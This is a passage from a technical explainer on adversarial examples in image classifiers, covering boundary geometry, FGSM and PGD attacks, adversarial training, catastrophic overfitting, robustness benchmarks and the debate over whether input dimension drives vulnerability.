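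In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this to classifiers with curved boundaries. They also considered partly random, partly adversarial noise, where the attacker looks for the smallest successful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The length required is about √(n/m) times the shortest distance to the boundary. If m is 1% of n, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the shortest distance, and it may still be imperceptible.

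The result for curved boundaries holds only if they are flat enough, because random noise must be much larger than an attack to reach the boundary, which could bend over that distance. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. Their theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least about 5n/m times the shortest distance to the boundary. That is 5,000 times for m = n/1,000, and more than 750,000 times for a single random direction and the 224 by 224 photograph.

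Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four networks, one for MNIST, one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the input dimension, the average required length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length. This agreement suggests that the boundaries are nearly flat around most images. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries also looked flat, except where the regions of several classes meet, and the curvature in these slices met the condition for m = n/1,000. They didn't estimate the curvature in the full space, which they considered difficult, so the evidence is stronger for partly random noise than for the full √n gap.

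One demonstration restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. These combinations formed a subspace with only one dimension for every 228 input values, yet it contained an invisible perturbation that made a network output "pineapple".

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry allows an inference in the opposite direction, from how often noise causes errors to how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every input value. In a linear classifier, this noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed distance, also with standard deviation σ. If the image lies at distance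 d from the boundary, the error rate μ is the probability that a normal variable exceeds d/σ. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Ford and colleagues call this the half-space model, because the errors fill everything on one side of a plane.

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The formula for this distance doesn't include the dimension n, but the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows with n. For an input with three values, the noise is typically 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. For a CIFAR-10 picture, it is 5.54 long, more than 20 times that distance. A 1% error rate under fairly strong noise therefore implies an error very close to the original picture.

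To see whether neural networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each test image. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a budget. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the error was close to the linear prediction for most images. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. The formula is only approximate for individual images. For one picture of a panda, it predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

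Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as expected, given that the networks make errors in noise. Isoperimetric theorems, which concern how much of a space lies near a given set, lead to a related limit for noisy images without assuming linearity. The half-space formula also shows that a low error rate gives little protection. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is still about 0.48 away when the error rate is one in a million.

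MNIST is an exception, where a well-known adversarially trained network resists small perturbations but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to apply a threshold to each pixel, which discards small changes and breaks the linear relationship.

### Training on random noise

In a 2014 experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on random noise, used as a control for adversarial training, did little to protect networks from adversarial perturbations. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST digits when each pixel was changed by ε = 0.25 along the sign of the loss gradient. The error was 86.2% after training with random changes of +ε or −ε in every pixel, and 90.4% after training with changes drawn uniformly from the range between −ε and +ε. Adversarial training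 reduced it to 17.9%. The networks trained on noise had an average confidence above 97% in their wrong answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the failure by noting that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so most noisy inputs are hardly more difficult than the originals, and some are easier. In the half-space model, random changes of ±0.25 per pixel cause errors about 1% of the time if the boundary is 0.58 away, so a classifier can do well on such noise with its boundary that close. With equal weights, an aligned perturbation of the same size moves an MNIST digit up to 7 units towards the boundary, about twelve times the 0.58 needed to reach it.

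Ford and colleagues moderately improved adversarial robustness by training on much stronger Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of up to 0.4 per value, almost 13 times the common attack budget of 8/255. Adversarial training still moved the decision boundary further from the inputs than noise training did.

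## The gradient sign step in deep networks

A deep network's output changes almost linearly with its input over a short enough distance. The network has no single weight vector whose signs an attacker could copy, but the attacker can use the signs of the input gradient instead. How well this works depends on whether the network stays close to linear over the full range of allowed perturbations, which only experiments can show.

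### From the linear rule to the loss

Let L(x) be the loss on image x with its correct label, and let ∇L be the input gradient of that loss. The first-order expansion, which keeps only the first two terms of the Taylor series, approximates the loss after a perturbation δ as

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L·δ.

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear score, with ∇L in place of w, so the argument for linear scores carries over. Under a max norm budget ε, the perturbation that raises it most is

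δ = ε sign(∇L),

and the predicted increase in the loss is ε‖∇L‖₁, or ε times the 1-norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule, in which the predicted increase is ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

For example, suppose a network assigns a probability of 90% to the correct class of a CIFAR-10 picture. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.105. If the entries of the gradient have an average absolute value of 0.02, the 1-norm over 3,072 values is 61.4. With a budget of 8/255, the predicted increase in the loss is 1.93. This would bring the loss to about 2.03, which corresponds to a probability of 13%. Changing a single value by 8/255 would typically raise the loss by only 0.0006.

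Unlike in the linear case, the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each image. The predicted increase in loss is only approximate, even when the scores are exactly linear, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the scores. For example, a logistic regression model with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.049. A sign perturbation that shifts the score by 6 changes the margin to −3 and raises the loss by 3.0, but the formula predicts a rise of only 0.28 because the loss is nearly flat at a margin of 3. The signs of the perturbation are still exactly right, so a poor prediction of the loss is weak evidence against linear scores.

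### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Compute the input gradient by backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients for training.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Change every input value by ε in the direction of its sign, and clip any value that leaves the valid range.

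The gradient sign step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem for each image, which took a lot of computation.

FGSM makes its entire move using the gradient at the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this version:

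1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and change every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

The third step is projection, which under a max norm budget is clipping. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) writes it as min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, aᵢ)), where xᵢ is the original value and aᵢ is the value after the latest step.

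If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient's signs would be the same at every step, and PGD would end up at the same point as FGSM after enough steps. A difference in accuracy under the two attacks therefore indicates that the loss is not linear within the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a budget of eight grey levels, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps of two levels each, and 45.8% after 20 steps.

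An attack that follows gradients could get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss.

### The results of 2014

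The first demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues used GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network at the time. A single gradient sign step with ε = 0.007 changed its classification of a photograph. On the scale to which GoogLeNet converts pixel values, this is about one grey level. That was a single example, but they also measured error rates on whole test sets:

| Model | Test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
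|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Perturbations at the MNIST budget are easy to see. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it doesn't convert directly into grey levels.

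The RBF network's confidence falls as an input moves away from its stored templates in any direction, whereas a linear unit responds more strongly the further the input moves in the direction of its weights. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on unaltered digits and almost zero on the altered digits it misclassified. It still misclassified more than half of the altered digits, and a stronger attack might have caused more errors.

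RBF networks also generalise poorly, because their units don't tolerate ordinary variations in an image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both types in deep networks with quadratic units, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error on its training data. They suggested that networks are vulnerable because designers choose components that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. The failed attempts fit this idea, but they may reflect only the training methods available in 2014.

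They also tested whether adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks, which averaging several networks should remove. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

### Whether networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues counted the success of FGSM as evidence that networks behave linearly, although the attack would also succeed if the loss curved upwards along the chosen direction. They obtained more direct evidence by moving an image of a 4 along its sign perturbation and plotting the ten class scores of a maxout network. The curves consisted of visibly straight segments, and wrong classes kept the highest score over wide ranges of ε. A maxout network is built from linear pieces, so its scores along any line must consist of straight segments. The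 evidence for linear behaviour is therefore that the segments were long enough to see, and it comes from only one image.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the first-order account on many convolutional networks of one design, which they trained on CIFAR-10 using several defences at various strengths. Some defences penalised the gradient directly, while others used FGSM or PGD perturbations in training. The researchers then attacked each network with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels, and recorded how often the predicted class changed.

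Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, whichever defence had produced it. One-step and many-step (PGD) adversarial training also gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This suggests that curvature mattered little at this perturbation size, since PGD training can follow a curved loss and should otherwise have had an advantage.

The relation can't hold for all networks, because multiplying every score by a constant changes the loss gradient without changing any decision. It holds among networks of similar design and training. The experiment limited perturbations to only about a sixth of the usual 8/255, so it mainly supports near-linearity over very short distances. At larger limits, Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations were less and less correlated with the gradient at the original image. Some had a negative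 dot product with it, which means they would lower the loss in a linear model.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear, apart from a constant, until one of its units switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that works through the network one layer at a time, calculating where each unit switches along a straight line through the input space, and so counts the linear pieces along that line exactly. For three CIFAR-10 networks, the line from a black image to a test image crossed between about 2,600 and 14,100 pieces on average.

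Sotoudeh and Thakur then compared the path from an image to its FGSM version with a path of the same length in a random direction. If the linear explanation required both images to lie in one linear region, the FGSM path should contain a single linear piece. It contained many pieces, usually more than the random path. On one of the two image datasets they tested, the median ratio of pieces on the FGSM path to pieces on the random path was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76. They concluded that the explanation's fundamental assumption is false.

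However, a function with many linear pieces can still be close to linear overall if its slope changes little from one piece to the next, as in a gentle curve drawn with a thousand short straight lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the linear explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path and found an average difference of more than 250%. This difference is much stronger evidence against the linear explanation than the number of pieces.

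Even so, the attack can still work when the gradient changes a lot. The exact change in the loss between x and x + δ is the dot product of δ with the average gradient along the path, so the sign step works if this average agrees well enough with the signs at the starting point. Suppose the starting gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture has entries of equal size, and the average gradient differs from it by 2.5 times that size in every entry, with random signs. The effects of these differences mostly cancel, and typically alter the increase in the loss by only 2.5/√3,072, or 4.5%. If differences of the same size instead systematically opposed the original signs, they could reverse the effect of the attack.

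The linear argument thus requires the gradient's effects to keep adding up along the path, but the path doesn't have to stay within one linear region. The CIFAR-10 experiments are evidence that this condition holds at a budget of about one grey level. The gap between FGSM and PGD, and the perturbations that run against the starting gradient, show that curvature matters at larger budgets.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

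Adversarial training tries to lower the highest loss an attacker can cause. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. In practice, the trainer attacks each training image with the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. As the network changes, so do the perturbations.

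Replacing the inner maximum with its first-order estimate gives L(x) + ε‖∇L‖₁, so training penalises the 1-norm of the gradient as well as the ordinary loss. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss before and after the attack equally, which makes the penalty (ε/2)‖∇L‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that with 2-norm attacks, the method approximates double backpropagation, a 1991 technique that penalises the 2-norm of the gradient. Double backpropagation was designed to improve generalisation rather than to defend against attacks.

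The CIFAR-10 experiments confirmed this correspondence: at the same ε, training on one-step attacks and penalising the matching gradient norm produced nearly the same gradients, accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the gradient's 1-norm also reduced its 2-norm in proportion, and vice versa, as would happen if the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated values of similar size. Protection against one kind of attack then extends to the other, unlike in the sparse linear classifiers described earlier, where pruning changed one norm relative to the other.

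Penalising the weights is a cruder substitute for training on perturbed inputs. In a deep network, one perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every unit, so a penalty on all the weights overestimates the damage an attacker can do. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks successfully on perturbations with ε = 0.25. When they applied L1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

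Adversarial training also improved accuracy on ordinary digits in that work. It cut a maxout network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting PGD takes much larger networks than ordinary classification does. Their smallest networks could classify well after ordinary training but assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

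The penalty acts only at the training images, and its effect may not carry over to new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

### When single-step training fails

A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM perturbations either by keeping the loss low throughout the permitted region or by bending the loss so that the sign step lands at a point where it is low, while it remains high at other points nearby. For example, suppose the loss along the step rises from 0.1 to 3 halfway and falls back to 0.1 at the end. FGSM takes the whole step at once, so it misses the peak and finds no error. PGD, with steps a tenth as long, can climb to the peak and find one. Researchers call this gradient masking because adversarial examples still exist but the gradient at the image no longer leads to them.

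The 2014 results may show a trace of it. The adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of digits perturbed with its own gradients, but 19.6% of those perturbed with the original network's. If the adversarially trained network's own gradients had been a good guide, the attack that used them should have been stronger. The difference is small, and Goodfellow and colleagues didn't interpret it this way.

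Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large budgets learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. These networks performed poorly on unaltered images and had no resistance to PGD. At smaller budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so single-step training was reasonable.

The failure can also come suddenly after a period of successful training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In an experiment in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it happened around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD collapsed, and the losses under FGSM and PGD, which had been similar, moved apart. Gradient alignment fell sharply at the same time. This is a measure of local linearity based on the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random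 nearby point.

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require depth. In the same work, it also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies a set of small filters across the image. Setting one filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

Newer methods postpone the problem. N-FGSM, for instance, adds random noise to an image before taking the single step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared it with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The comparison also included N-AAER, a single-step method with an additional penalty. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, was:

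| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| Ten-step PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

Up to 16/255, N-FGSM came within about one percentage point of PGD training. At 32/255 it provided no protection at all.

### Penalties on nonlinearity

If a bent loss can mislead the attack used in training, one remedy is to penalise the bending. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures it by the largest error of the first-order expansion within the budget:

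γ = max over permitted δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L|.

By this definition, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by more than ε‖∇L‖₁ + γ. If both terms are small, the loss can rise only slightly anywhere in the permitted region, including between the image and the end of a step.

The method first searches for the perturbation δ that maximizes the expansion's error γ. It then adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on γ and one on |δ·∇L|, the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts for that perturbation. Like PGD training, the search uses gradient steps, but it needs far fewer.

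Both penalties are necessary. Penalising only the nonlinearity would leave a network exposed if its loss were linear but steep, while penalising only the gradient at the image would allow the loss to rise sharply a short distance away. A robust network therefore has to be nearly flat around its inputs, which also makes it close to linear there. This fits another finding by Sotoudeh and Thakur, that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same paths than ordinary networks. It also qualifies the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Linearity lets the effects of small changes add up, but the size of the gradient determines how large the total is.

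### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack but ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest AutoAttack accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%, up from the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD in 2017. For ImageNet at 4/255, the highest is 62.12%. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024. Comparing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results doesn't isolate the effect of image size, because the budgets and the numbers of classes also differ.

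Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The two record networks correctly classify 93.6% of such images in CIFAR-10 and 78.80% in ImageNet, compared with 99.5% and 91.0% for the best undefended networks. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel compared each defended ImageNet network with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 8.5 percentage points.

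The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet records may be too high, because both belong to networks that use MeanSparse, a processing step added after adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse raised a network's AutoAttack accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%, but RobustBench also lists 42.25% under an attack that replaces the added step's gradient with a more useful approximation. The apparent gain therefore came from a misleading gradient, and the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores could have the same weakness.

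*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracies for networks without MeanSparse, measured on a sample of 1,000 images with perturbations of up to 4/255. Eleven of its networks scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Their accuracies were 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD with 100 steps, so even a long PGD attack misses some adversarial examples.

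## Whether the shift outgrows the score as the dimension rises

A larger shift makes a linear classifier easier to fool only if the clean score, the score of the unaltered input, doesn't grow along with it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the shift w·δ can grow in proportion to n while no pixel changes by more than ε. In their main objection to this dimension claim, Tanay and Griffin replied that the clean score w·x is also a sum of n products. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as inputs are added, they argued, w·x grows in proportion to n too, and the ratio of the shift to the clean score stays constant.

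Suppose an image with 1,000 inputs has a score of 50, and the attacker can shift the score by 2. With 10,000 inputs of the same kind, the score would be 500 and the shift 20. The shift is ten times larger, but it is still 4% of the score.

### The same digits at two sizes

Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s at the original 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, which raises n from 784 to 40,000. They enlarged the images by linear interpolation and, at both sizes, added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel, on the 0-to-1 scale. Each classifier misclassified 2.7% of the digits.

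They then moved the test digits along the weight vector until 99% were misclassified. This took a shift with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √n (28 and 200, respectively) gives about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, or roughly 40 grey levels. The altered digits looked equally disturbed at both sizes, although the large ones had 51 times as many pixels.

Tanay and Griffin concluded that a high-dimensional problem is not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples. They also argued that image resolution can't explain why a linear digit classifier fails only under plainly visible changes while an ImageNet network fails under invisible ones.

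Their result is a counterexample to the claim that more inputs always make a classifier easier to fool. It doesn't show that the ratio stays constant in general, because interpolation adds no new detail. Without the noise, all the enlarged digits would lie in a 784-dimensional subspace of the 40,000-dimensional input space. A photograph taken at a higher resolution contains new detail, and a classifier may learn to use it. The classifiers in the test were also trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, or stronger regularisation, than the best accuracy required. Tanay and Griffin found in the same work that weaker regularisation lets much smaller perturbations succeed.

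### One neuron with many inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reached a different growth rate by asking how large a neural network's weights are in practice. They were correcting Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction of growth in proportion to n, but their argument is also relevant to Tanay and Griffin's work.

Before training, programs set a network's weights at random. The signal would grow from layer to layer if the weights were too large and shrink if they were too small, so programs usually give each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs its neuron receives. For a neuron connected to n pixels, the variance is 1/n, so a typical weight has a size of about 1/√n.

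This keeps the clean score stable as n grows. The weights have random signs, so the score's variance is the sum of the variances of the products wᵢxᵢ. Each product has variance xᵢ²/n, so the sum is the average squared pixel value, which doesn't depend on n. With weights of this size, the sign perturbation shifts the score by about ε√n, as in the earlier equal-weight example. The shift grows more slowly than n, but the clean score doesn't grow, so the ratio of shift to score still rises.

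The same growth appears under the other norms if the budget rises with n so that the change per pixel stays fixed, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose.

To keep the shift constant, the average weight would have to shrink as fast as 1/n. Starting with smaller weights would not help, because they would also shrink the clean score. In a deep network, they would make the signal vanish and training impossible.

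### A worked comparison

The two arguments make different assumptions about the signs of the products wᵢxᵢ. Suppose one greyscale image has 28 by 28 pixels and another has 280 by 280, so √n is 28 for the first and 280 for the second. Every pixel is 0.25 lighter or darker than mid-grey. If we measure pixel values from mid-grey, each entry of x is ±0.25 and a uniformly mid-grey image scores zero. The attacker may change each pixel by ε = 0.01 (about two and a half grey levels).

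| Case | n | Clean score | Shift | Shift divided by clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of size 1/√n that match the input's pattern | 784 | 7 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| The same | 78,400 | 70 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| Weights of size 1/√n with signs unrelated to the input | 784 | 0.25 (typical) | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| The same | 78,400 | 0.25 (typical) | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Small image with unrelated signs, before copying | 784 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
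| Each pixel copied into a 10 by 10 block, each weight copied and divided by 100 | 78,400 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.12 |

If the ratio of shift to score is above 1, the attacker can overturn the decision. With matching weights, every product is positive, so the score and the shift both grow as √n and the ratio stays at 4%. With unrelated signs, the shift is the same, but about half of the products are negative and most of the sum cancels, so the ratio grows tenfold when n grows a hundredfold.

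The ratio doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. If the weights had size 1 at both resolutions but unrelated signs, the clean score would typically rise from 7 to 70 and the shift from 7.84 to 784. This would meet Tanay and Griffin's condition that the weights and pixels keep their distributions, but the ratio would rise from 1.12 to 11.2. For the ratio to stay constant, the products must also agree in sign to the same degree at both resolutions.

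Copying pixels preserves that agreement if all 100 copies of a pixel receive the same weight. Dividing the weights by 100 keeps the score at its old value, but the ratio would be the same without the division. With the division, the 2-norm of w falls from 1 to 0.1, so the 2-norm distance to the boundary rises tenfold, as does the side length of the image. Tanay and Griffin's budgets of 4.6 and 31 follow nearly the same rule.

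Someone could also enlarge the image and draw new random weights for all 78,400 pixels. The weights within a block would mostly cancel because they multiply identical pixel values, but an attacker could change each copy separately so that every change moves the score in the same direction. The typical score would be 0.25 and the shift 2.8, as in the case with unrelated signs.

Training may not remove these differences. Gradient descent changes each weight of a linear classifier in proportion to its input value, so the weights on exact copies of a pixel always receive the same update. Any initial difference between those weights remains unless a penalty on large weights gradually shrinks it. This may be why Tanay and Griffin's regularised linear classifiers showed no effect of image size, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' deep networks became more vulnerable when trained on images enlarged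 by copying pixels.

### The cancellation condition

The smallest budget that reaches the boundary, ε* = |w·x| / ‖w‖₁ for a classifier with b = 0, separates exactly into two factors:

ε* = (|Σ wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wᵢxᵢ|) × (Σ |wᵢ||xᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ|).

The left-hand factor measures how much of the score remains after positive and negative products cancel. It equals 1 if all the products have the same sign and is close to zero if the positive and negative products nearly balance. The right-hand factor is an average of the absolute input values, with more weight on inputs that have larger weights in the model. If b is not zero, the formula works with x measured from any point on the boundary.

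In the worked comparison, the average absolute input is 0.25 at both image sizes. If the weights match the inputs in sign, no terms in the score cancel, and the flipping budget is 0.25, or 64 grey levels, at both sizes. If the signs are unrelated, cancellation leaves only about 1/√n of that score, so the typical flipping budget falls from 2.3 grey levels in the small image to 0.23 in the large one. If the small image is instead enlarged by copying its pixels and their weights, the budget stays at 2.3 grey levels.

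A classifier whose weights have signs completely unrelated to its inputs would only be guessing, but one with enough inputs can be accurate despite a lot of cancellation. Suppose each product independently has a 51% chance of pointing towards the correct class. On average, 2% of the total remains after cancellation, which puts the boundary 1.3 grey levels away with either 784 or 78,400 inputs. With 784, chance variation often exceeds this advantage, and the classifier is right about 71% of the time. With 78,400, the advantage is 5.6 standard deviations, and the classifier is almost always right. In this example, adding inputs leaves the average image equally far from the boundary but allows a classifier to be accurate at that distance.

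Real inputs are correlated, which affects how much their contributions to the score cancel. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) formalises the comparison between shift and score for attacks that have a 2-norm budget and leave the true class unchanged. Exposure to these attacks depends on ε times the length of the part of w perpendicular to the true rule's weight vector, divided by the standard deviation of the clean score. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, this standard deviation is proportional to the 2-norm of w, however many inputs there are. If neighbouring pixels rise and fall together and have similar weights, their contributions reinforce each other and the score varies more.

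How the balance between the shift and the score changes with resolution in trained networks has to be determined empirically. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that networks become easier to attack as resolution rises, but they did not determine whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible.

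### When the inputs themselves change scale

The ratio can also grow without extra cancellation if individual inputs shrink while the budget stays fixed. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give an example of a model that predicts a number y rather than a class. Each of n inputs carries y/√n plus noise, and the model gives every input a weight of 1/√n. Its average squared error on clean data is 1/n, which goes to zero as inputs are added. The 1-norm of the weights is √n, so a max-norm attack can shift the prediction by ε√n, and the error under attack grows without limit.

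This result depends on how the inputs are scaled. In another model, Ribeiro and Schön add independent inputs of equal variance while keeping the number of training examples fixed. When many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, the model uses the one with the smallest 2-norm. That norm shrinks roughly as 1/√n because the weight is spread over more inputs, so a 2-norm attack of fixed size does less damage. They conjecture, with support from experiments, that the 1-norm settles near a constant, which would mean that a max norm attack does about the same damage however many inputs there are.

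If the same inputs are instead divided by √n to keep the average length of the input vector constant, the weights must become √n times larger to give the same clean predictions. The 1-norm of the weights then grows as √n, so max norm attacks do more damage as the dimension rises. As Ribeiro and Schön point out, dividing the inputs by √n is equivalent to multiplying the attacker's budget by √n while keeping the inputs unchanged. Pixel values have the same range at every resolution, so dividing them by √n with a fixed budget would exaggerate the effect of image size.

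A similar choice determines how well robustness carries over from training data to new data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) compares how well sets of linear classifiers can fit random labels with and without a max norm attack. This ability gives an upper bound on how far performance on new data can fall below performance on N training examples. If the 2-norm of w has a fixed limit, the attack adds a term of order ε√(n/N) to the bound, so N has to grow in proportion to n to keep this term constant. If the 1-norm has a fixed limit instead, the added term doesn't depend on n.

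### A high-dimensional problem without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin built a problem in which nothing cancels. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it separated both the training images and new ones perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and nearly equal on the right.

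When pixel values are measured from mid-grey, every pixel on the right contributes to the score with the same sign. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change each of these 5,000 pixels by 0.5, which is half the full range. The change needed per pixel is the same at any resolution. At the boundary, the right half is mid-grey, and a person would also place the picture between the two classes. Changing each pixel by another 0.5 in the same direction produces a genuine member of the other class. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples, even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

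Tanay and Griffin found that a small change to the training data was enough to create adversarial examples. They replaced 5% of the images with noise, so that even the best classifier would get half of those wrong, an error rate of 2.5% overall. With regularisation, the weight vector stayed within about 3 degrees of the line joining the two class averages, and the classifier remained robust. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the corrupted ones, and its weight vector turned by about 87 degrees.

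If the boundary still passes midway between the class averages, turning the weight vector by 87 degrees reduces an average image's distance from the boundary to about 5% of its former value. The change needed to cross the boundary, spread over the whole image, falls from about 90 grey levels per pixel to about four. Tanay and Griffin describe these perturbations as barely perceptible. To fit the corrupted images, the classifier had to rely on patterns in the noise. On new images, the contributions from such patterns mostly cancel, but an attacker can make them add up.

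The two versions have the same number of inputs, so dimension alone can't account for the difference. In *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, a later article for a wider audience, Tanay concludes that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples. A problem with two inputs has them if the boundary is tilted and runs close to the data, while a similar problem with 785 inputs has none if the boundary passes midway between the classes. Many inputs can still contribute indirectly. Tanay notes that when natural images barely vary in most directions, a classifier can tilt its boundary along those directions to fit its training data perfectly.

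### Whether distance to the boundary has an upper bound

Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, goes further and claims that linear models don't have adversarial examples at all. Part of the argument repeats Tanay and Griffin's point that the score to overcome, w·x, grows as inputs are added. Dube then argues that no small budget is enough in general, because an input can be arbitrarily far from the boundary. The proof is that points in n-dimensional space can lie at any distance from a flat boundary.

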